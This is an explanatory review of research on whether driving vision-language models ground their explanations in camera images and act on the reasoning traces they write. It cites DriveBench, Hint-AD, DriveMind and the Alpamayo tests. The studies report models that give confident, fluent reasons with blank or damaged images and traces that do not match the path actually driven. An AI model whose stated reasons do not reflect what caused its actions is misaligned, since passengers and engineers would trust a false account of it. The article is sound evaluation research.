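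Atakishiyev and colleagues found similar failures in the video trial behind the four-way table, which used a related model called Video-LLaVA. When asked leading questions, the model gave a reason for a left turn that never happened and cited a red light in a scene with no traffic light. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* attributes such errors to the language prior, the tendency of a question's wording to outweigh the image. Other researchers have tested this tendency by removing the image. The trials used few scenes, all picked by the researchers who ran them, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

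A narrator connected to the steering could have rejected the false left turn. False assumptions about what the car perceived are harder to catch, and passengers will make them in good faith. Suppose a car brakes for a phantom object while a real pedestrian waits on the pavement, and a passenger asks, "Are we stopping for her?" A narrator that relies on the video and the question would probably answer yes, and so present the passenger's guess as the car's reason for braking.

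Atakishiyev and colleagues propose training the models on misleading questions, so that a model asked a question with a false premise about a left turn would begin its answer by correcting the premise. This training should make the answers more accurate but not more faithful.

### Where a road-watching narrator is enough

One advantage of this design is that passengers can understand a sentence without learning to read a heat map. Another is that a model that needs only a camera works with any car, including one whose manufacturer keeps its software secret. Training also takes little computing. Kim and colleagues trained their model in less than a day on a single graphics card. In *ADAPT*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained theirs in about 13 hours on four cards. They also built a version that takes video from a front-facing camera and gives spoken descriptions and reasons in real time,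 and they point out that speech is especially useful to passengers with impaired vision.

This design is good enough for telling passengers what is around them or making an archive of driving video searchable. As the Tempe comparison suggested, keeping the narrator separate from the driving system can even improve safety, if the narrator announces the person ahead and doesn't claim that the car is stopping for her. Most of the design's problems arise when the narrator gives reasons for the car's actions.

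An explanation from a separate model is not enough for a passenger who wants to know whether the car has detected a pedestrian, or for an engineer looking for a fault. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest storing the car's actions with the model's questions and answers to help investigators after a crash. Investigators could learn most of what such a log contains by watching the video, and it would have held none of the internal records that the NTSB relied on in Tempe.

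### Giving the narrator the car's own percept

Some later work still relied on human annotators but had them record different information. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that the BDD-OIA dataset labels complicated scenes with the objects that influence the driving decision. This makes the reasons more specific, but people still choose those objects.

Jin and colleagues linked the two tasks more closely in ADAPT, where one video encoder feeds both a part that writes text and a part that predicts control signals such as speed, and all three are trained together. Judges rated 90.3 per cent of ADAPT's reasons correct, compared with the 66.0 per cent reported for the weakly linked 2018 system. The comparison is loose because ADAPT's judges also saw a human-written description of the action. When they judged ADAPT's own description and reason together,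 the figure fell to 82.7 per cent. The text and control parts can still run without each other, so sharing an encoder does not ensure that the sentence names what determined the control signal.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a more important change in *Hint-AD* by giving their language model the driving model's own data on tracked objects, their predicted movements and the planned path. They call text produced without such intermediate outputs "declarative" and criticize it as mere justification. During training, the language model also has to answer questions about how many objects of each type there are, where they are, how fast they are moving and where the car plans to go. The correct answers are taken from the driving model, so if that model has tracked three pedestrians on a street with two, the language model is trained to answer three.

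This addresses the flaw in BDD-X, at least for those questions. Ding and colleagues also found that the text agreed much more closely with the driving model's perception outputs than a declarative version did. When they withheld the data on tracked objects, the CIDEr score for object descriptions dropped from 342.6 to 120.3, so the descriptions depended on those data. For the sentences that explain the driving, however, the researchers trained and scored the model on explanations that people wrote for 34,000 moments in an existing driving dataset. The model could therefore correctly include the phantom pedestrian in its count and still give a reason that a human observer would have given.

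The closer link also makes the design less convenient, because engineers have to adapt the connection whenever the driving model's intermediate format changes, and an end-to-end network with no such outputs needs a different connection. Speed is less of an obstacle for routine explanations. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, the slower of the two versions took 0.89 seconds to process the images and finish a text of average length.

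BDD-X remains in use. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) trains on it and takes ADAPT as its direct motivation. The same study mentions LINGO-2, which its developer, Wayve, describes as the first closed-loop vision-language-action driving model tested on public roads. A model of this type outputs both the words and the driving commands, and "closed-loop" means that its commands move the car. No separate model writes the explanation, but the words and the commands can still have different causes inside the same model.

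## Vision-language models that explain a scene without using the image

A vision-language model that explains a car's actions from camera images is useful in an unusual scene only if its answers depend on those images. Researchers call this dependence visual grounding and measure it with a counterfactual test, in which they damage or remove the image, keep the question the same, and compare the answers. If a model describes a street equally well with and without the image, the description probably comes from the wording of the question and from what streets are usually like.

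### DriveBench: the same questions with good, damaged and missing images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ran this test on 12 models. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They chose 200 moments from nuScenes, a dataset of drives filmed with several cameras, and based the questions on an earlier benchmark, DriveLM. Perception questions are mainly about what an object near the car is doing, and prediction questions are about where such objects will go. Planning questions are about what the car should do, and behaviour questions are about how it will steer and how fast it will drive.

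The benchmark has 17 settings: the original images, 15 kinds of artificial damage, and a completely black image. The damage includes darkness, fog, snow, water on the lens, lost frames and motion blur. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only commercial model tested. Nine were general-purpose open models, and two, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, had extra training on driving data.

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers to 200 perception questions with three options: going ahead, turning left or turning right. "7B" means a model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

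| | Clean image | Darkened image | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 53.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 |

The human participants answered questions about a sample of only 15 moments, but the image damage clearly hid things from them. Their accuracy averaged about 61 per cent across the 15 kinds of damage. GPT-4o averaged about 57 per cent, close to its score on clean images, and removing the image made almost no difference to its accuracy.

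Replacing the image with a black one changed accuracy by less than three points for six of the 12 models and lowered it by 17 points or more for the other six. The large drop is the better result, since a model that relies on the image should do badly without it. Several models fell below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Some of their answers may have been refusals, which would count as wrong here but are the right response to a black image.

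GPT-4o could have used the image even though its average score was the same without it. The image could have corrected some guesses and misled the model on others, so that it answered different questions correctly in the two settings. Only a question-by-question comparison would rule this out.

Xie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to score answers to open-ended questions and the explanations given with multiple-choice answers, both out of 100. Without an image, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.8 to 73.2 on planning and from 51.3 to 49.1 on prediction, which had only 61 questions. The larger Qwen2-VL fell from 61.3 to 53.4 on planning but from 49.4 to 5.6 on prediction. DriveLM-Agent fell from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning but from 44.3 to 4.7 on prediction. Planning scores may hold up because much sound advice, such as keeping a safe distance, applies on almost any road. Xie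 and colleagues describe the scores with and without images as closely aligned, which is true of GPT-4o but not of the other two models' prediction scores.

### Explaining a black image

One perception question was about an object in the rear camera's view, identified by its coordinates. With the clean image, the larger Qwen2-VL chose "going ahead" and explained that the object was a car in the lane ahead, apparently moving in the same direction. With a black image, it made the same choice but explained that the object was in the centre of the image, with "no visible indicators of turning or stopping".

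That is true of any black rectangle. The coordinates in the question gave the position, and the rest would fit almost any vehicle near the middle of a frame. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both answers 75 marks. The first explanation was also wrong, because a car in the rear camera's view is behind, not ahead.

In another case, the same model's guess scored higher than its answer with the image. The question was how the car should respond to an object at its back left, which was a motorcycle. With the image, the model confused the motorcycle with a stop sign near it in the picture, recommended stopping for the sign, and scored 43. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. Both recommendations were wrong, because the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. The lower-scoring answer named the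 stop sign, so anyone with the image could have discovered the confusion. That would have made it more useful to an engineer than the guess about a pedestrian, which gives no clue to what went wrong.

An answer that isn't based on the image can also be accurate. Xie and colleagues covered one scene with simulated water splashes and asked Qwen2-VL to list the important objects. It listed traffic lights and pedestrians, although neither was visible in the damaged images. The real scene contained a red light and a person on a bicycle, so the model had produced a roughly correct list just from what street scenes usually contain.

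A model can also use the image but rely on a misleading feature. After the researchers added motion blur to a scene, GPT-4o answered that the car was driving fast, which they attribute to the blur. Because the blur was artificial, it carried no information about the car's speed, but the answer still matched the reference answer and scored 100.

### How the data and the marking hid the problem

Because most driving is straight ahead, "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6 per cent of DriveLM's questions about the car's own behaviour. A model can therefore do well by always giving that answer, and training on such data rewards it for doing so. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, the dashcam dataset whose annotators wrote the explanations used to train the 2018 text generator.

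The researchers rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but "going ahead" was evidently still correct for half of the perception questions. Both LLaVA-1.5 models scored exactly 50 per cent in every setting, and the researchers' analysis indicates that both models answered "going ahead" every time. The fair baseline for the table is therefore 50 per cent, and no model beat it by more than 10 points, even with a clean image.

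The questions gave further clues by naming the camera and the object's coordinates. Xie and colleagues also favoured cases that GPT-4o could already interpret correctly, taking this as a sign that the image held enough information. If some of those correct answers were guesses, the selection favoured questions that a model can answer without the image.

GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the answers from text alone. For open-ended perception questions, 30 of the 100 marks were for clarity, conciseness and grammar, which a model can earn without an image. In one planning example, GPT-4o recommended slowing or stopping for a turning truck, while the reference answer was to continue at the same speed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the recommendation 86 marks when it had only the two answers and the marking scheme. It gave 65 when the researchers added the question, and 60 when they also added a description of the objects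 in the scene.

Scores based on matching words were no better. DriveLM-Agent scored far higher than the other models on one of them, ROUGE-L, but lower than GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that training on driving data had mainly taught DriveLM-Agent the template of the reference answers.

The models could often detect that an image was damaged, and when asked what kind of damage it had, the best were right about 52 per cent of the time. Most models became less accurate when a perception question mentioned the damage, partly because they now answered that the image did not allow a conclusion. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Without the hint, the models seldom mentioned the damage, and a passenger who asks why the car is slowing down has no reason to say that the camera is wet.

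### Changing the weather and the wording

A black image is an extreme test, and a car would rarely encounter one. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added subtler tests in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*. They asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 320 images from the driving dataset BDD100K and 200 from nuScenes. They used fixed rules to derive the correct answers from the datasets' existing labels, so the scores did not depend on a language model's grading.

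| | Weather questions correct (%) | Answers that changed with the weather (%) | Negated weather questions correct (%) | Spatial reasoning set correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 13.4 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 69.3 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 72.1 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 32.6 | 44.2 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 27.9 | 52.2 | 72.1 |
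| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 | 78.8 |

The weather questions ask for a driver's decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights. Even with the image, some models leaned heavily towards one answer. Moondream favoured yes, and was right on 76.0 per cent of the questions whose answer was yes but only 46.5 per cent of those whose answer was no. SmolVLM favoured no, with 43.8 and 85.8 per cent. When the researchers replaced the images with blanks, models often still gave confident recommendations and did not refuse consistently. The main paper describes this result with examples but no accuracy figures, so it agrees with DriveBench but doesn't show how common the failure is.

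**Changed weather.** The researchers generated foggy, rainy and snowy versions of clear scenes without changing the street layout. On average, the models changed 29 per cent of their answers. This figure has no ideal value, because fog should change some answers, such as one about headlights, but not all of them, and the measure counts every change, whether or not it improves the answer. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but three models that changed theirs less often were more accurate.

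Moondream's 13 per cent is harder to excuse. Moondream correctly answered 80.2 per cent of the questions about night scenes but only 36.6 per cent of those about clear days. A model that recommended caution in every scene would produce the same pattern.

Paraphrasing a weather question left the answer unchanged in 79 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models did much worse when the question contained a negation, such as asking whether headlights are *not* required. Five of the six scored close to or below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A model that overlooked the word "not" would get the negated question wrong whenever it got the original right, and Moondream's scores come close to this pattern. A passenger who asks such a model "Is it unsafe to go?" could get the answer to "Is it safe to go?"

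The spatial reasoning questions ask where vehicles and pedestrians are, what they will do next and how the car should respond. Five models scored between 69 and 79 per cent. The paper's separate scores for questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no imply that about three quarters of the correct answers were no. A program that always answered no would therefore have scored about 75 per cent and beaten every model except Qwen2.5-VL. On the planning questions alone, no model scored above 62.3 per cent.

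### Confidence when the image is damaged

A model that guesses would do less harm if its confidence fell when the image was poor. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs trajectories as well as text. The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches to the images in four sets of questions.

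On questions from French driving theory tests, none of the models lost more than 2.2 points of accuracy under any kind of image damage. But on a set based on nuScenes, which asks what objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing, glare cut accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent for Qwen3.5, from 38.0 to 29.8 for Gemma 4 and from 50.0 to 45.1 for Alpamayo 1.5. The accuracy of DriveFusionQA, a small model trained for driving questions, rose from 35.3 to 36.4.

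The drops in accuracy are evidence that most of these models had been using the clean images. They also suggest that how much a model relies on the image depends on the question, since it can recall a traffic rule from training but needs the image to count the cars on a particular street. Mammen and colleagues did not test a blank image, so their figures cannot show how much of the remaining accuracy came from guessing.

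The main measure of confidence was expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right 40 per cent of the time has a gap of 50 points. On the nuScenes set, glare widened Qwen3.5's gap from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding the gap to its accuracy gives an average confidence of about 92 per cent with clean images and 93 per cent with glare, even though its accuracy dropped by almost 13 points. Gemma 4's figures give nearly the same result.

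Mammen and colleagues also tested an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to an answer. They measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the same set, glare lowered the result for Qwen3.5 from 67.0 to 60.0 and for LLaVA-OneVision, another general-purpose model, from 64.7 to 52.1. Alpamayo 1.5 was the most accurate of the five models on clean images, but the score barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones there, with a result of 51.7. The result was slightly better on damaged images, between 52.3 and 60.5.

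The researchers then tried a method that gives more weight to the relevant parts of an image while the model answers. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the driving theory questions by 7.4 points but worsened the measures of its confidence. The accuracy gain suggests that the model had been leaving useful information in the image unused. The method usually added less than a second, but it added up to three seconds for one model on one dataset, which would make a spoken warning late.

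### What fills the gap when the image is poor

When an image loses information, the answers in these experiments often shift towards what is typical on roads but stay just as fluent. A typical scene is a good guess for most of a drive, but it is least reliable in the poor weather and unusual scenes that also cause perception errors. For example, a description based on typical scenes would be unlikely to include Elaine Herzberg and her bicycle.

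Suppose glare hides a pedestrian from a car's perception system, and a vision-language model using the same camera explains the car's driving to a passenger. The car keeps its speed, and the model outputs "The road ahead is clear." The passenger may take this as confirmation from a second observer, but the model based it on what roads are usually like, not on the image. Some designs try to prevent such false reassurance by withholding a reason when the visual evidence is too weak.

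No one knows how often deployed cars produce ungrounded explanations. The models in these experiments answered questions about stored images, and all except GPT-4o, which is now old, were open models that a carmaker might never use. Xie and colleagues report that their findings also hold when a model receives several frames in sequence, but an onboard system with continuous video, lidar and a map has more information than any model they tested. Much of the damage to the images was also artificial.

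An ungrounded answer is evidence that the model neglected the image when giving that answer, but it does not show what controlled the vehicle. Alpamayo 1.5 is designed to drive, but Mammen and colleagues tested only its question answering and did not score its trajectories. The model could describe a street from learned patterns and still steer correctly around what was there, or describe the street well and steer badly. Showing whether its trajectory depends on its text would require a counterfactual test that changes the text and checks whether the trajectory changes.

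## Whether driving models act on the reasons they write

A vision-language-action model usually generates its reasoning trace before its trajectory. If the trace reads "Slow down for the pedestrian" and the car then slows, a passenger will assume that the reasoning caused the car to slow. Since 2025, several research groups have tested that assumption by deleting traces, contradicting them or comparing them with the planned path.

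### One model, two outputs

Much of this research uses Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. A vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and generates a short text that states a driving decision and its causes. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which determine the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

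The action expert has access to much more than the trace. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each of its layers draws jointly on what the vision-language model computed from the images, the motion history and the text. If *x* stands for the images and motion history, *c* for the trace and *a* for the trajectory, the model works in the order

*p*(*c*, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

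The last term lets the text affect the trajectory but does not require it to. If the action expert gives the text no weight, *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) equals *p*(*a* | *x*), and the car follows the same path whatever the text is. Some other designs prevent this by computing every decision from named concepts.

Text and trajectory can match even when neither affects the other, because they can have a common cause. For example, an internal representation that includes a pedestrian could produce both the words "slow down for the pedestrian" and a braking trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some architectures generate the two from shared visual features without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the text. One reason is that long written reasoning takes too much time for real-time driving.

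### Driving without the reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether a driving model needs the reasons it writes. They built a dataset, DriveMind, from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. For each moment, the dataset combines camera images with text giving the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces. It received the true positions of nearby objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain that path as if predicting it. The traces are therefore rationalizations of human driving, like the reasons in BDD-X, though they draw on much better information about the scene.

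The researchers trained separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL on different combinations of this material. They tested each copy on 200 scenes from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans but other road users do not react to it. Both scores are out of 100 and apply to three-second plans.

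| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle and route data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Images, vehicle and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| Vehicle and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Images, reasoning, current state and route, but no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| Images, reasoning and route | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27 |
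| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to how well the model planned. Removing the car's recent positions and current state made its plans much worse, while removing the route had little effect. A model can plan well without images in this test because a car mostly continues what it was doing over three seconds. If the human driver had already begun braking for a red light, the recent positions would show the braking, and the model could continue it without detecting the light.

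Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model's trajectory depends on its text. This is a fair criticism of the table, but Song and colleagues also intervened directly on the model trained with everything. When they replaced the decision in its trace with an incompatible one from another scene, the scores barely moved, at 92.39 and 92.17. Swapping in images of a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

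The image swap is the stronger evidence against using the traces as explanations. If the path stays the same when the images change, the red light played no part in the plan, even if a trace reads "stopping for the red light" and describes the light correctly.

### The decoupling hypothesis and its probe

Song and colleagues hypothesize that these models plan mainly by a shortcut from the vehicle data, and that training leaves the reasoning as a by-product rather than a step toward the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

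Their analysis of the model's attention weights adds less support than they suggest. As the model produced the trajectory, the final layer gave 27.0 per cent of its attention to the vehicle and route data, 19.4 per cent to the trace and 1.8 per cent to the images. The trace's share is considerable for text that is supposed to have no effect, and in the earlier layers measured, the trace received more attention than the vehicle data. Attention weights, like the heat maps from the 2018 explanation system, are also weak evidence of what caused the output.

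In the same study, reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs and training favours those that score best, did not improve the full model's planning. The rewards covered only the accuracy of positions and speeds and the format of the answer. They did not depend on whether the trajectory matched the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about training that rewards such a match.

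The researchers offer a probe that others can apply without retraining a model. The tester adds a false sideways speed, set as a fraction of the car's real speed, to the vehicle data and measures how far the end of the planned path moves. The tester then divides that distance by the shift the false speed alone would produce, which is 3 metres for a false speed of 1 metre per second over a three-second plan. The ratio measures how much the model relies on the speed it is given. When the false speed was a tenth of the real speed, the model trained with reinforcement learning moved its endpoint by an average of 5.9 metres and had a ratio of 2.17, so it overreacted to the false figure. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, had a ratio of 1.35.

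A good planner should take its own speed into account, so some response to it is correct. The probe also measures how much a model relies on vehicle data, not on its written trace, so a model could pass by planning from the images and ignoring the trace.

A second version of the probe tests more directly whether the model acts on the reasons it writes. It mirrors the car's recent sideways movement, so that a history of drifting left becomes one of drifting right. The planned path then reversed direction, but the trace still contained correct reasons for the original turn. Song and colleagues found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

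### Contradicting the reasons

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models on scenes from nuScenes. Their benchmark includes 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the car's path (*r* = −0.1).

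A correlation across models is poor evidence for their conclusion that language and planning are decoupled. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even if it were measured precisely as zero, that would show only that models good at one task are not especially good at the other. Each model might still act on its own text.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests this directly, using a scene in which the car is accelerating through a green light at an open junction. The researchers replaced each model's trace with five contradictory ones in turn: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing; the light has turned red and the car must brake immediately; accelerate; turn left; and turn right. They repeated this with the images, the motion history or both masked. If the text determined where the car went, the five paths would diverge.

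| Inputs left besides the injected text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD | Two general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Images | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history | No effect | Some effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect | Unusable paths |

When the researchers masked only the trace, Alpamayo 1.5's path also stayed the same. The path of OpenREAD, another driving model, changed somewhat. OpenREAD's results suggest that text can affect its path but that camera input normally has more influence.

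Ignoring the written reason may be good driving. If the text says to brake for a red light when the light is visibly green, a planner that relies on the camera is safer than one that follows the text, but the text then no longer explains what the car does.

The experiment covers a single easy scene, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. Alpamayo's result in the bottom row is also strange. The model had no images or history there, so the text was its only description of the scene, yet five incompatible instructions produced the same path. Either the action expert never uses the text, or the injected text did not reach it in a usable form.

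### Training the words and the path to agree

NVIDIA designed Alpamayo to avoid this kind of mismatch between reasoning and action. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate examples can produce reasoning traces that contradict its trajectories. The training data contain 700,000 video segments with structured traces. Each trace names a driving decision from a fixed list and cites only causes that were observable in the preceding two seconds.

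A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for planning a safe, smooth path close to the human driver's. The second is for the quality of the reasoning trace, which a separate reasoning model grades from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. The third is for consistency between the trace and the planned path. Software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the trace, and compares the two. This third reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if either differs or the software can't interpret the text.

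Models trained on traces drove better than models trained on trajectories alone. In difficult scenes, the average error over six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The share with close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding the reward for reasoning raised the traces' average grade from 3.1 to 4.5.

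The driving gains are evidence that learning to give reasons helps a model drive, but they don't show that the model acts on those reasons. Practice at explaining could improve the internal representation that both the explanations and the driving depend on.

The consistency reward has a similar limit, because a model can earn it either by making the trajectory follow the text or by making the text describe a trajectory it would have produced anyway. The reward also depends only on the manoeuvre, not the reason for it, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same amount for the same braking.

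The grade for reasoning has the same weakness as training on BDD-X, because the reference trace describes the road rather than what the model perceived. A trace can still receive a high grade for mentioning a pedestrian the model did not perceive. The consistency reward provides some protection, since a trace that describes slowing receives no reward if the path keeps the same speed.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding consistency also makes models worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of their causal questions correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for the general-purpose model on which it is based. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from driving, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because it is based on three models that differ in many other ways.

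### Independent tests of Alpamayo

The best evidence that Alpamayo's text does affect its driving comes from Manalu and colleagues. They took each model's own trace, edited it, and let the model plan again with the same images and settings. One edit rewrote the decision, for example from nudging right around a truck to nudging left. Others deleted the text or replaced it with filler. Because any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

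Δ = *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase)

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original. They then compared Δ with the effect of blanking the cameras. In the table, 100 per cent would mean that the edit moved the path as much as blanking did. The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

| | Effect of rewriting the decision (%) | Effect of deleting the trace (%) | Stated left or right matched the path |
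|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 14.9 | 6.8 | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 10.1 | 25.9 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.7 | 7.4 | Too few to judge |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its trace, which contradicts the result from the single green-light scene. Changing the decision in two other ways also moved its path, by 14.5 and 18.3 per cent, but moved Alpamayo-R1's path by only 2 to 3 per cent. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison is some evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the link between trace and path.

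The link between a model's written reasons and its driving is still weak. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's written decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. By comparison, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that braked to a stop at 3 metres per second squared would end about 47 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. Some edits required much smaller changes, but the average suggests that the path seldom changed as much as the new decision implied.

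Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace had practically no effect, although contradicting it did. Most likely, the trace normally repeats information the action expert already gets from the images, so removing it makes little difference, but a false trace pulls the path off course. On an ordinary drive, such a trace can therefore influence the car even though the car would drive much the same without it.

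AutoVLA shows the reverse pattern. Its text and its path usually agreed about left and right, but deleting the reasoning trace affected the path more than changing the trace's content did, so something other than that content must account for much of the agreement. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words and the turn.

Alpamayo's scores for left and right are no better than chance, but they may understate how often the model moves in the direction it states. The researchers compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended. Many of Alpamayo's sideways movements are nudges, which are temporary by definition. Also, on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left will still end up to the right.

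Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked by hand whether Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories matched its reasoning traces. They collected 150 pairs from scenes chosen for variety, so the rates may not hold for everyday driving. A trace counted as reliable if it was true to the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty traces failed, 43 of them at least partly because they described the scene wrongly or without enough evidence. The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable traces. Of the 26 trajectories that did not, 27 per cent were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of the 74 that did.

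Yu and colleagues also summarise two related studies. VLADriveBench, a benchmark that edits reasoning traces in simulation, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions and that ORION's does not, which is consistent with the table above. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. A common cause could explain this difference, since a disturbance large enough to alter the model's representation of the scene would tend to change both the trace and the trajectory.

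### Telling a cause from a common cause

It may not matter to a passenger whether the text causes the trajectory, because an explanation only has to name the cause to be faithful. If the same internal representation of a pedestrian produces both the braking and the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian", the sentence is faithful even though editing it wouldn't change the braking. The experiments that found little effect from editing traces therefore don't prove that the traces are unfaithful.

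As in the example of the 100 stops, a match between a model's written reasons and its driving when perception is right can't show whether the model acts on those reasons. Editing the text or finding a perception error can help show whether it does.

| How the text and trajectory are connected | If a researcher changes only the text | If a perception error makes the trajectory ignore a pedestrian |
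|---|---|---|
| The text causes the trajectory | The trajectory changes | The text leaves her out |
| One internal representation causes both | The trajectory stays the same | The text leaves her out |
| Each draws on the inputs separately | The trajectory stays the same | The text may name her |

A real model can fit more than one row. The DriveMind models fit the bottom row best, because their trajectories hardly depended on the images their traces described. Alpamayo 1.5 seems to fit the first row and one or both of the others, since editing its text has some effect and blanking its cameras has a much larger one.

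The design in the top row has a safety drawback, because if the text steers the car, an invented reason becomes a driving error. In one of the unreliable traces that Yu and colleagues collected, the stated decision is to keep distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. If the car slowed as though the vehicle were in front of it, the trace would be a faithful report of a perception error, whereas if it drove on normally, the error was only in the text. The 43 traces with errors of this kind are therefore a better test of faithfulness than the 100 reliable ones.

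### A pedestrian in the text but not in the trajectory

Suppose a driving model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian" as a woman steps off the kerb at a crossing ahead, while its trajectory keeps the car at 30 mph. The text describes the road accurately, and a passenger who reads it has reason to leave the braking to the car. But it doesn't explain the trajectory, because her presence is no reason to maintain speed.

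An engineer can narrow down the fault with two counterfactual tests. In the first, the engineer erases the woman from the images and runs the model again. If the trace still mentions a pedestrian, the model wrote that without relying on her being in the images. If the trace no longer mentions her but the trajectory stays the same, only the text depended on her. In the second test, the engineer puts her back and changes the text to "Stop now". If the car brakes, the action expert can respond to text, but other inputs outweighed the original sentence. If it doesn't, the expert is probably planning without the text.

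Manalu and colleagues ran a version of the first test by digitally removing objects that the traces had named. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is better grounding than many general-purpose models show when the image is removed. But the new trajectory did not always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but the path stayed almost the same.

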